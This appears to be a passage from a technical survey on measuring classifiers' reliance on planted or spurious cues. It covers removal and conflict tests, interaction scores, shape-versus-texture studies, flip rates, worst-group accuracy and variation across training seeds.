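Trained classifiers show the same difference. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid textures over the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They assigned each class a texture and varied how often the texture on a photograph matched its class. They then trained simple classifiers on seven fixed representations of the photographs, most of them from pretrained networks.

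| Training pictures with matching texture | Accuracy with texture removed | Accuracy in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 65.9 | 56.9 |
| 75% | 62.7 | 44.9 |
| 100% | 35.6 | 11.4 |

Between 10% and 75%, accuracy fell by only 3 points when the texture was removed, but by 12 points when it contradicted the object. The classifiers could still recognise the objects nearly as well, but they followed the texture more often when the two conflicted. At 100%, they got more than a third of the pictures right without the texture, although the conflict result alone would suggest that they had learned almost nothing about the objects.

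A large drop after removing the cue can also mislead, as with Hinns and Martens's zebras, because the model may rely on both features jointly. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) added a single pixel to pictures of handwritten digits and used its position to indicate the digit. They tested networks on the pixel alone, the digit alone and both together. Networks trained on the full variety of handwriting used only the pixel, and those trained on nearly identical digits used only the digit. Networks trained on an intermediate variety were accurate only when both were present.

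### Small boxes in CIFAR-10

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, planted a box of 3 by 3 pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs, whose position indicated the class. In one experiment, 60% of the training pictures had a box. After training, they fine-tuned the network on 2,500 pictures without boxes to see whether this would end its reliance on the boxes. They tested it on pictures with no box, with a box in the position for their class, and with a box in a random position. They also tested it on randomly chosen photographs with a box added, where the box's position determined the right answer.

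The table gives their results for fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, the setting that controls how much each step changes the weights. Each figure is an average over three runs. The bottom row is for networks they trained only on the 2,500 pictures without boxes.

| Training pictures with a box | No box | Right box | Random box | Random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
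| 70% | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| 80% | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| 90% | 67.2 | 95.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
| None | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.7 |

In the 60% row, accuracy falls by 22.7 points when the box is removed, which looks like moderate reliance, but by 74.8 points when the box is put in a random position, which looks like the network uses little else. Both results make sense if the network can recognise most photographs without the box but usually follows the box when it conflicts with the photograph.

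If the random boxes fall evenly on the ten positions, a tenth of them are right by chance, and the mixture formula then implies that the network correctly classifies about 15% of the pictures with a wrong box. The same calculation for the random photographs suggests that it follows the box in about 82% of disagreements. Both figures describe pictures whose box and photograph disagree, and together they account for 97% of the answers.

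So the box and the picture's content are largely redundant for this network, which follows the box when the two conflict. The redundancy is unsurprising, because 40% of the original training pictures had no box and the network had to classify them by their content. The network still does better with the box, so the redundancy is incomplete.

The 83.4% probably understates how well the model can classify images from the box alone, because the photograph in that test set usually points to a different class. Neutral scenery would not conflict with the box, but Lubana and colleagues had no test set of boxes on neutral scenery, and none with both features removed.

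Further down the table, the removal and conflict results move in opposite directions. As the share of training pictures with a box rises from 60% to 90%, the accuracy lost by removing the box grows from 22.7 to 28.2 points, and accuracy on random photographs drops from 83.4% to 46.6%. The 90% network is worse at recognising photographs without the box, but it also follows the box less often when the box contradicts the photograph.

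Fine-tuning may explain this. At a lower learning rate, accuracy on random photographs stayed between 90% and 91% in all four cases, so the larger updates seem to have made the model prioritize the box less. Whatever the cause, a single number for "reliance on the box" would hide one of the two trends.

The bottom row is a control. Networks trained without the box scored the same with and without it, so the box doesn't hide anything important in the photographs. The large effects in the other rows must come from what those networks learned about the box.

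### Do single edits predict the effect of combined edits?

Lubana and colleagues offer a proposition that would make testing combined edits unnecessary. They treat a picture as the product of independent factors, such as the object's shape and the box's position. They call a model invariant to a factor if changing that factor doesn't change the model's average loss, a measure of its errors. According to the proposition, a model that is invariant to each of two factors is also invariant to changing both at once.

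The proof makes the changes one after the other. Write f(x) for the model's answer to picture x, C for an edit of the cue and G for an edit of the genuine features. Then

f(C(G(x))) = f(G(x)) = f(x).

The left-hand equality uses invariance to C, and the right-hand one uses invariance to G.

Now suppose both edits are removals, x is a picture of a dog with a star, and the model follows the redundant rule "mark if present, otherwise animal". The model still outputs "dog" when either feature is removed, but it can only guess when both are, so f(C(G(x))) need not equal f(G(x)). Removing the star makes no difference when the dog is in the picture, but the proof applies this result to a picture from which the dog has already been removed.

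The proposition's assumptions exclude this case. If the factors are independent, every combination of their values can occur in the data, so invariance across the data also covers the combined edit. Experimenters who plant a cue deliberately break this assumption by tying the cue to the label. Removal can also give a factor a value that it never has in the data, as when the dog is removed from a dog photograph. There is also a smaller gap between the definition, which concerns average loss, and the proof, which requires the answer to each picture to stay the same.

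Randomization is a stricter test than removal. When the mark and the animal are the only features, no accurate model can be unaffected both by randomizing the mark and by randomizing the animal. If circles accompany cats in training, then for a dog with a circle the model would have to answer both "dog", to be unaffected by the mark, and "cat", to be unaffected by the animal.

The problem returns when a third feature also indicates the class. Suppose that the dogs are always on grass and the cats always on carpet, and that a model predicts whichever class at least two of the mark, the animal and the floor indicate. Randomizing any one of them leaves accuracy at 100%, because the other two still indicate the right class. Randomizing two makes both of them wrong in a quarter of the pictures, and accuracy falls to 75%. The training pictures of Scimeca and colleagues, in which colour, shape,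 size and orientation all indicated the class, would allow a model like this. Experimenters therefore need to test combined edits even when no edit lowers accuracy on its own.

### The dispute over shape and texture

In a related debate over whether image networks recognise objects by shape or by texture, researchers disagree about conflict and removal tests. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the texture of an elephant. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly chose the texture's class, while people mostly chose the shape's.

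This result depends heavily on how the pictures look. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background. When Wolff and Wolff masked the background and tested a standard network, ResNet-50, its choices changed from 78.6% texture to 66.3% shape. Shrinking the masked objects to half their size raised the same network's shape choices to 87.7%. In a planted-cue test, the cue should therefore have the same size and strength in the conflict pictures as in training.

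Kim, Lee and colleagues (*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, 2026) criticise the usual score, which divides the number of shape answers by the total number of shape and texture answers. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The standard test also restricts the networks to a short list of classes. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all the ImageNet classes, the networks on average named the shape's class for 4% of the pictures, the texture's class for 21% and neither for about three quarters. With more than two classes, experimenters should report how often the model follows the cue, the genuine features, and neither.

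Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, weakened one kind of information at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces, and reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy a ResNet-50 and human volunteers kept.

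| Edit | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Shape shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | 83 | 97 |
| Shape shuffled, 6 × 6 grid | 28 | 76 |
| Texture smoothed | 80 | 98 |
| Colour removed | 92 | 100 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the shapes of an object's parts. They also weakened two kinds of information together, which is necessary to check for redundancy. The networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

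*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* objects that the two edits may not be equally destructive, because shuffling a picture into 36 pieces could remove more information about its category than smoothing does. To compare edits, the researchers computed a standard set of image statistics for each picture, without using the networks under test. They defined J as the spread of these statistics between categories divided by the spread within them. Their damage index is 1 − J(edited)/J(original), so an index of 0.5 means the edit halved the separation between categories.

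They blurred pictures to reduce texture and warped them to disrupt shape, at many strengths. At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy after blurring than after warping. This reverses the earlier conclusion and suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

A common scale is needed, but it can't explain the whole reversal, because the edits changed too. At one example setting, before any matching, four of the five networks already did worse on blurred pictures than on warped ones. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping, compared with the 28% Burgert and colleagues found after fine shuffling.

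Blurring also damages shape. It reduced one of the two shape measures, the one based on edges, to 0.57 of its original value. The researchers fitted the index, using up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 pictures on which they measured the original separation. The unedited pictures therefore probably look better separated than new ones would, and part of the measured damage may only reflect how the edited pictures differ from those used for fitting.

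Neither paper settles whether networks rely more on shape or on texture, because the answer depends on the edits used. A planted-cue test has a milder form of this problem, since a watermark is easier to erase completely than an animal. If removing the watermark causes a larger drop than removing the animal, that may be because the edit meant to remove the animal left much of it visible.

### When an edit changes more than it should

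An edited picture may be so unlike the training pictures that the model fails for reasons unrelated to the missing feature. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 began to predict labels such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least important patches first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the predictions had little to do with the part still visible.

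Training with patches missing greatly reduced this effect, but it produces a different network from the one the experimenters wanted to test. Vision transformers offer another solution because they process a picture as separate patches, so experimenters can leave some out instead of painting over them. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer's answers stayed stable or at least sensible when patches were left out, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends this method for the same reason. However, the positions of the remaining patches still give a rough outline of what was removed, such as a dog.

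Adding a cue can be just as disruptive. In another dataset, Lubana and colleagues attached a picture of clothing to each CIFAR-10 photograph as the cue. Networks that had never seen the clothing in training scored 48.5% without it and 31% with it, a 17.5-point drop that reliance on the cue cannot explain. Running every edit on a model that never learned the cue is an easy way to detect such effects.

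Removing a cue can also make the genuine features easier to detect, a problem already noted for Wolnitza and Dellen's dots. When Park and colleagues' textures matched the class only at chance level, removing them raised accuracy from 57.9% to 65.9%. With a more predictive texture, this gain would offset some of the accuracy lost by removing the cue, making the model's reliance on the cue look weaker than it is.

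Some edits add features that can affect the result themselves. Shuffling the pieces of a picture, for example, creates straight edges where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues measured the effect of these edges by drawing them on unshuffled pictures. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the edges alone and 7% after shuffling. A newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 91% and 35%. Burgert and colleagues point out that the edges explain only part of the loss. That part may be about half in ResNet-50 and much less in ConvNeXtV2. Some of the apparent difference in how much the networks rely on shape therefore comes from how sensitive they are to grid lines. Drawing the lines also interrupts some contours, so this control slightly overstates their effect.

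Removing a cue inside the network, by replacing the internal signals at its location, can also leave traces. In tests by Wang and Lu, this worked in early layers but lost most of its effect in later ones. The loss was lasting in 86 to 93% of their picture pairs, and it typically started about 60% of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue had spread to other locations.

The genuine features can also carry information about the cue. A bird cut out of a lake photograph may keep a thin fringe of water, so some of the background remains. In the style-transfer pictures, Kim and colleagues found signs that the transferred textures still contained shape. To check for such leaks, experimenters can train a separate classifier to tell whether a picture had the cue before they removed it. They should use pictures from a single class, some that had the cue and some that didn't,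 so that the classifier can't succeed just by recognising the animal.

If the cue doesn't always match the label, unedited pictures in which the two conflict can be used for the test. *UNMASK* (2026) takes this approach with text classifiers. It selects texts that contain a suspected cue but have a different label from the one the cue suggests, and measures how often the classifier gives them the suggested label. It then compares this rate with the rate for texts without the cue.

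For example, suppose 400 cat pictures in a test set have the dogs' watermark and 1,600 do not. If the model labels 60 of the marked cats as dogs (15%) and 80 of the unmarked ones (5%), the difference is about seven standard errors, far too large for chance. As with the accuracy bound, the pictures must be new to the model. The comparison shows only that the watermark influences the model's answers. To learn whether the model can recognize dogs without the watermark, experimenters have to remove it from the dog pictures.

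## Turning the measurements into a degree of reliance

Testing a model on the edited test sets gives up to six accuracies, which researchers usually condense into one or two numbers. This discards information, so two models that use the cue in different ways can get the same score.

### Removal drop, cue-only gain and interaction

The removal drop is accuracy with everything intact minus accuracy with the cue removed. It measures how much the model loses without the cue while the genuine features are still there. The cue-only gain is accuracy with only the cue present minus accuracy with neither the cue nor the genuine features, so it measures what the cue achieves by itself. The interaction compares having both with having each alone:

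interaction = accuracy with both − accuracy with the cue alone − accuracy with the genuine features alone + accuracy with neither.

Rearranging the terms shows that the interaction equals the removal drop minus the cue-only gain. It is negative when the cue matters less with the genuine features present than without them, and positive when it matters more. The table lists all three quantities, in percentage points, for the five invented dog-and-cat classifiers.

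| Invented model | Removal drop | Cue-only gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-only | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Genuine-only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0 | 48 | −48 |
| Joint | 48 | 0 | +48 |

The removal drop and the cue-only gain together separate all five models because each model has a different pair of values, though no single column separates them all.

This works only if accuracy is at chance when both features are removed. If the edits leave another clue in place, such as carpet under every cat, the model can score 98 in all four conditions. Then its drop and gain are both 0, like those of the genuine-only model.

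A common alternative is to compare the removal drops of the two features. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, asked crowd workers whether the regions that a network responded to belonged to the object or to its surroundings, and then added noise to those regions. For the class "drake", a male duck, noise in the surroundings lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on the duck lowered it by less than 5%. Two removal drops also separate the five pure types, but two drops of 0 could mean either that the features are redundant or that the model uses neither, an ambiguity that the cue-only gain avoids. The small drops for the duck are ambiguous too, since noise on one part of it may barely lower accuracy if another part is enough to identify it.

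Chance levels differ between experiments, so it helps to divide the drop and the gain by the accuracy with both features minus the accuracy with neither. Plotted as (drop, gain), the pure types are the corners of a square, with cue-only at (1, 1), genuine-only at (0, 0), redundant at (0, 1) and joint at (1, 0). The partial model is at the centre.

Wolnitza and Dellen's networks with 100 hidden units scored 96% with both cues, 85% with the symbols alone and 77% with the dots alone, where chance was 33%. For the dots, the removal drop is 11 points, the cue-only gain is 44 and the interaction is −33. Dividing by 63, the gap between the score with both cues and chance, gives a drop of 0.17 and a gain of 0.70. This is about halfway between the redundant corner and the centre.

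### What the averages hide

A model could handle half of its photographs redundantly and half jointly. Removing the watermark would leave accuracy at 98 on the redundant half and lower it to 50 on the joint half, for an average of 74. Removing the animals would do the same. The four accuracies would be 98, 74, 74 and 50, the same as the partial model's, because the interactions of −48 and +48 cancel.

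The averages still limit the share of photographs that the model can handle redundantly. If it treats every photograph in one of the four pure ways, the normalised drop is the share it handles by the cue alone or jointly, and the normalised gain is the share it handles by the cue alone or redundantly. The redundant share is therefore at least the gain minus the drop, and at most the gain or one minus the drop, whichever is smaller. For Wolnitza and Dellen's networks, these limits are 52% and 70%. For accuracies of 98, 74, 74 and 50, they are 0 and 50%, so the averages cannot show whether there is any redundancy.

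To find out, experimenters have to compare the four conditions photograph by photograph. Scoring each answer as right or wrong is often too coarse for this. If a model outputs "cat" whenever it detects no evidence, it may classify a cat photograph correctly in all four conditions, whichever feature it normally uses.

The model's raw class scores carry more information. Wang and Lu measure a cue's effect on a single picture as the score for the originally predicted class with the cue, minus the score for that class without it. If the edit inserts random scenery, the scores will also depend on that scenery, so it is best to average over several versions of each picture.

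Using scores raises another problem, because the interaction depends on the scale. Suppose a model's score for "dog" minus its score for "cat" is 4 when a photograph has both features, 2 when it has either one and 0 when it has neither. The interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so the effects of the two features add up. The standard conversion turns these scores into probabilities of 98%, 88%, 88% and 50%, and the interaction becomes −28 percentage points. If the model handles every photograph this way, its accuracies are 100%, 100%, 100% and 50%, and the interaction is −50 percentage points, which is full redundancy.

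All three descriptions are correct. Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds results fit this pattern because the raw scores for bird and background were roughly additive, although either feature alone was usually enough for the right answer. Anyone who reports "redundant reliance" should therefore specify whether the term refers to scores, probabilities or answers.

### Counting changed answers

The flip rate is the share of pictures for which an edit changes the model's answer. For N pictures x₁ to x_N and an edit C,

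flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(C(xᵢ))],

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) uses the same quantity under the name "rate of flipped predictions".

A flip rate can reveal changes that cancel out in the accuracy. Suppose that removing a watermark from 1,000 photographs turns 60 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones. The removal drop is 4 points, but the flip rate is 8%. The standard error of the drop is √(60 + 20 − 40²/1000)/1000, or 0.9 points. Treating the two test sets as unrelated samples with accuracies of, say, 90% and 86% would give a standard error of 1.5 points, so it is better to edit the same photographs and keep the answers paired.

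The direction of a flip also matters. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) pairs harmful items with minimally edited harmless versions. It reports how often a model's two answers differ and how often both are right. The gap between the two rates is the share of pairs in which the model changed its answer the wrong way. Experimenters who replace a star with a circle can similarly separate flips toward the circle's class from flips away from it. The flips are evidence that the model uses the marks as intended only if more of them go toward the circle's class than away from it.

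Some answers flip after any edit. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) changed irrelevant details in case descriptions, such as an applicant's name, and asked language models for a decision on each version. Changing only the punctuation, or replacing one word with a synonym, flipped about 5% of decisions. Changing names and other demographic details flipped 2.2% on average, which is below that baseline and so is no evidence of reliance. Changing the prestige of a source in financial cases flipped 22.6%, which is clearly evidence of reliance.

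They also propose a stricter check that compares each targeted edit with 20 random ones and requires the targeted edit to "win" in more than 55% of cases. By their definition, an edit wins only if it flips the decision, so a flip rate of 22.6% could never pass. Subtracting the flip rate of the random edits would be a better test.

### Hermann and colleagues' reliance score

In their experiments on predictivity and availability, Hermann and colleagues measured reliance with 900 artificial inputs that covered every combination of 30 values of each feature. Let ŷ be 1 or 0 for the model's two possible answers. Let s be +1 or −1 for the class that the more available feature indicates, and g the same for the other feature. With n inputs,

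reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷs| − |Σ ŷg| ).

The score runs from −1 for a model that uses only g to +1 for a model that uses only s. (Coding the answers as +1 and −1 would double this range.)

As long as the model's answers tend to agree with each feature, the inputs on which the features agree cancel out, and the formula reduces to the share of conflicts in which the model follows s minus the share in which it follows g. The score is therefore a conflict test, and like any conflict test it cannot distinguish "mark if present, otherwise animal" from "mark only", which both score +1. A score of 0 can come from adding up both features, from the redundant "or" rule, or from the joint "and" rule.

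Lubana and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with boxes on 60% of the training pictures. When the box and the photograph indicated different classes, those networks followed the box 82% of the time and the photograph 15% of the time, so a comparable figure for them would be about 0.67.

Hermann and colleagues subtract the statistically optimal classifier's reliance from the network's and call the difference shortcut bias. This correction can be large. In their standard setting, the two features are correlated within each class, and the less available one is right 90% of the time. If the more available one is right 85% of the time, the optimal classifier follows it in only about 16% of conflicts, for a reliance of −0.67. A network that followed the two features equally often would have a reliance of 0 and a bias of +0.67. One of their trained networks had a bias of 0.53.

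The comparison shows whether a model uses a feature too much. Testing attribution methods requires knowing how much the model uses it, justified or not, so the uncorrected score is more relevant there. The comparison also fails in the ordinary planted-cue design. When the cue and the genuine features both predict the label perfectly, many classifiers are optimal, and they can differ completely in their reliance.

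### Worst-group accuracy

Researchers who try to stop models from using a cue usually measure success by worst-group accuracy, which was also used for the Waterbirds figures. Each group is a combination of class and cue, such as marked cats, and a model that follows the cue will do badly on the groups where the cue points to the wrong class.

In *HullProbe*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) call this measure a proxy because it infers reliance from accuracy. They argue that a model can improve on the hardest group by memorising examples or becoming better calibrated while relying on the cue as much as before. The measure also requires the experimenters to know which pictures carry the cue.

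Low worst-group accuracy need not come from the cue either. In one of Mohammad and Younis's experiments on photographs of cars, networks trained with a very small corner watermark had a worst-group accuracy of 74%, but recolouring the watermark changed only 5% of their answers, so most of the errors in the worst group probably had another cause. Chance also lowers the measured worst-group accuracy, because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. With four groups of 50 pictures and a true accuracy of 90% in each, the lowest observed accuracy will average about 86%.

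### Swapping the parts of ships

Mohammad and Younis's own method measures reliance by changing parts of a picture directly. They applied it to classifiers that name a ship's type from a photograph, to find out how much these rely on the hull, which looks similar in many types, and how much on the superstructure, which includes the cranes and containers above the deck. They divided the hull and the superstructure lengthwise into three parts each. A program can replace any of these six parts with the same part of another ship, the donor, fitted to the original outline. Mohammad and Younis ran the classifier on all 2⁶ = 64 combinations of original and replaced parts.

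For each combination, let g be the share of donors with which the classifier still names the original ship's type. The main effect of a part is the drop in g when the program replaces that part, averaged over the 32 combinations of the other five parts. The interaction of two parts has the same form as before: g with neither replaced, minus g with each replaced alone, plus g with both replaced. Mohammad and Younis average it over the 16 combinations of the other four parts.

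With only two parts, the main effect would be the average of the removal drop and the cue-only gain. That average is 24 points for the partial, redundant and joint models, so the main effect has to be reported with the interaction to tell them apart.

Main effects accounted for 63% of the variation in g, and interactions between pairs of parts accounted for another 17%. Mohammad and Younis conclude from this that the parts' contributions largely add up. This is weaker evidence against redundancy than it seems. If a ship had two parts and the classifier failed only when both were replaced, main effects would account for 67% of the variation, even though the parts would be perfectly redundant. The percentages are also calculated by squaring the interactions, which removes the sign needed to distinguish redundancy from joint reliance.

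Pasting can confuse a classifier whatever the donor looks like. As a control, Mohammad and Younis repeated the swaps with donors of the same type as the original ship. Replacing one part changed whether the answer was right in 18% of cases when the donor was of another type and in 12% when it was of the same type. They attribute the 6-point difference to the differences in appearance between types. This assumes that the traces of pasting disturb the classifier equally in both kinds of swap. In a planted-cue test, the equivalent control is to cut out the watermark and paste in an identical one.

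They then tested the method on planted cues. The cue was one of two hulls, which matched the label 90% of the time in training, and the genuine feature was the superstructure. They used three pairs of hulls and five training methods, from ordinary training to methods designed to suppress a known cue, with three runs of each combination. Across the 45 runs, the flip rate after exchanging the hulls correlated at −0.94 with worst-group accuracy. With ordinary training, the flip rate averaged 56% and worst-group accuracy 20%. With the most effective method, they were 12% and 65%.

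This is good evidence that the flip rate ranks networks correctly when the cue is known. It does not directly test the six-part analysis, because each exchange replaced the whole hull and the check used raw flip rates without the same-type control. The check also judged the flip rates against the proxy that the method is meant to improve on.

The cars provided a check with cues of different strengths. In ordinarily trained networks, recolouring the cue flipped 82% of the answers when the cue was the colour of the car's painted parts, 30% when it was the background colour, and 5% when it was the small watermark. This is the expected order, but the cues differed in size, opacity and predictivity at once, so the result doesn't show that twice the flip rate means twice the reliance.

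Mohammad and Younis studied a network that classified ordinary ship photographs into 26 types with 77.6% accuracy. After the same-type correction, the hull accounted for 46% of the network's total sensitivity to swaps (95% interval 41 to 52%). They then put hulls of other types under 476 superstructures. The network predicted the superstructure's type in 73% of these combinations, the hull's type in 4.8%, and a third type in the rest.

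The results are compatible because they measure different things. A wrong hull often weakened the evidence for the right type without supplying enough evidence for its own type. The 46% is also a share of a small total, since swapping a part made an average corrected difference of only 6 points. Each conflict picture also kept the original ship's outline and background, so some of the 73% may be due to those and not to the superstructure.

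The same work shows that an attribution share can be a poor measure of reliance. In networks trained with hull colour as the planted cue, recolouring the hull flipped 39% of answers after ordinary training and 12% after the most effective treatment. The hull's attribution share in Grad-CAM, a heat map computed from a late layer of the network, fell only from 34% to 31%.

The method needs rigid objects that cameras usually capture from the same side, and it works with no more than about eight parts. Mohammad and Younis trust the direction of a comparison but not differences of 0.03 to 0.05 in the hull's share.

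### A text example

A feature can predict the label in a dataset without influencing the model. *UNMASK*, whose use of naturally conflicting texts came up earlier, adds a second test for this. One language model rewrites a text to remove a suspected cue while keeping its correct label. A program checks that the cue is gone, and a different language model checks that the label still holds. In a human audit, 94 of 100 accepted rewrites had kept the correct label. The researchers then calculate

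shift = probability of the suspected label after the edit − probability before it.

They classify a cue as used if the average shift is clearly negative.

In the main experiments, the classifier decides whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Ten surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, predicted the labels in the training data. The test confirmed that BERT, a language model from 2018, used nine of them and that its successor RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it had one of the stronger associations in the data, with an odds ratio of 10.

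If several cues occur in one text, the default edit removes them together, so the shift is an upper limit on what each cue contributes. On a dataset of toxic comments, all ten cues passed this joint test, but only nine passed in BERT when the edit removed one cue at a time. The tenth may have had no effect or may have been redundant with the others.

A similar ambiguity affects the study's negative control. In film reviews, none of the 13 sentiment-related patterns it could test produced a significant shift, and *UNMASK* counts them all as unused. But an edit that preserves a review's sentiment must leave other evidence of that sentiment in the text. If a classifier used every positive word redundantly, removing one pattern would barely change its output, so the removal drop of about zero could also reflect redundant use.

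### Information that is present but unused

Researchers sometimes look for a cue inside the network instead, by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the network's internal signals whether a picture had the cue. If the probe succeeds, the network encodes the cue, but the network's output may not depend on it. A planted-cue test needs evidence about the output, because attribution methods are supposed to explain the output.

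In the ship experiments, for example, the most effective way to suppress the planted hulls was to retrain only the last layer, the method from Kirichenko and colleagues' paper. The earlier layers stayed frozen, so they encoded as much about the hull as before. Yet the average flip rate was 12%, compared with 56% after ordinary training.

Genuine features can go unused in the same way. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph. The digits were random in one version of the data and almost always matched the class in another. A ResNet-18 trained with random digits misclassified 4.3% of test photographs with random digits, and one trained with matching digits misclassified 25.3% of them.

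To find out where the damage arose, they divided the network into six blocks and trained some on one version of the data and the rest on the other. When only the last block learned from random digits, about a quarter of the extra errors remained, giving an error rate of roughly 9%. The earlier blocks had learned from matching digits throughout, but they still encoded most of the information needed to recognise the objects, which the fully affected network made little use of.

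When the roles were reversed, so that only the last block learned from matching digits, there were almost no extra errors. The last block apparently came to rely on the digit only if earlier blocks had learned to make it prominent.

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mainly encode the cue, that deep layers mainly lose the genuine features, and that no single block accounts for the whole effect. "Shallow" here can include blocks past the middle of the network. In the ResNet-18, the fourth of the six blocks contributed most to encoding the digit, and the fifth contributed most when the cue was a person's gender in photographs of faces.

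Wang and Lu measure both sides of the distinction at every layer. They run the network on a picture with the cue and on a matched picture without it, and compare the internal signals. What they call locality is the share of the total difference that lies at the cue's position. They then replace the signals at that position with those from the cue-free picture and calculate

withdrawability = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score of the cue-free picture).

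Suppose the score is 8 with the cue, 5 without it and 5.6 after the replacement. The cue adds 3 points and the replacement removes 2.4 of them, so withdrawability is 2.4/3 = 0.8, and most of the cue's effect still depends on the signals at its position. In their tests, locality usually declined before withdrawability, so a cue's trace can spread well before a replacement at its original position stops working.

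## Training several models and reporting how their reliance differs

Every measurement so far describes one trained model. Suppose the experimenters train a second model on the same photographs and change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Its accuracy will probably be almost the same, but its reliance on the cue may be quite different.

### Why equal accuracy leaves reliance open

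D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind. Statisticians call the wider phenomenon the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a Rashomon set as all the models of a chosen type whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. A model that meets this bound belongs to the set even if no training procedure would ever find it.

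In the star and circle photographs, ordinary accuracy doesn't show whether a model relies on the marks or the animals. The same ambiguity arises in much simpler models. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) started with 1,000 artificial features and collected the 1,000 best models that could each use only a few of them. Feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600, with a similar importance score, because the two were so strongly correlated that they were nearly interchangeable.

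D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the cue predicts the label better than the genuine features do. In those cases, a model has to use the cue to reach the best accuracy, so repeated runs should share the same fault. Label reassignment creates such cases on purpose. Runs can differ most in their reliance when the cue and the genuine features are each sufficient to predict the label.

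### One hundred language models with the same score

The best-known demonstration comes from language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on the standard MNLI dataset, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test pairs, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

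A model can do well on MNLI by predicting that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the other sentence. McCoy and colleagues therefore also tested their models on HANS, which includes pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

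D'Amour and colleagues extended this experiment to pretraining. They pretrained a larger BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. Accuracy ranged from 83.4% to 84.4% on test pairs from the same genres as the training data, and from 83.8% to 84.7% on other genres. It varied much more on HANS and on most of the other tests designed to expose shortcuts. The rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and HANS accuracy was only 0.07, so choosing the model with the best ordinary score would not have helped to find one that did well on HANS. Results on different shortcut tests were also mostly weakly correlated, so a model that doesn't rely on one shortcut may still rely on another.

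The pretraining and fine-tuning seeds both mattered, in proportions that depended on the test. D'Amour and colleagues report an F statistic, which compares the variation between pretraining seeds with the variation within them. With 20 fine-tunings per pretraining seed, the pretraining seed's share of the variance is (F − 1)/(F + 19). This share was about 16% for HANS (F = 4.95) and about 55% for one test with spelling errors (F = 25.1).

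They also measured reliance on gender directly, in models that score how similar two sentences are. They compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between a model's gender preference and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

### Newer evidence on seeds

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, valid strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested, while invalid strings failed both conditions. Either counting the brackets or checking their nesting was therefore enough to classify the training strings, as when a cue and a genuine feature always agree.

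All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. The researchers then tested them on strings with equal counts but faulty nesting, where 66 networks followed the counting rule every time and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Many three-layer networks fell in between. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, could move accuracy on these strings by more than 90 points.

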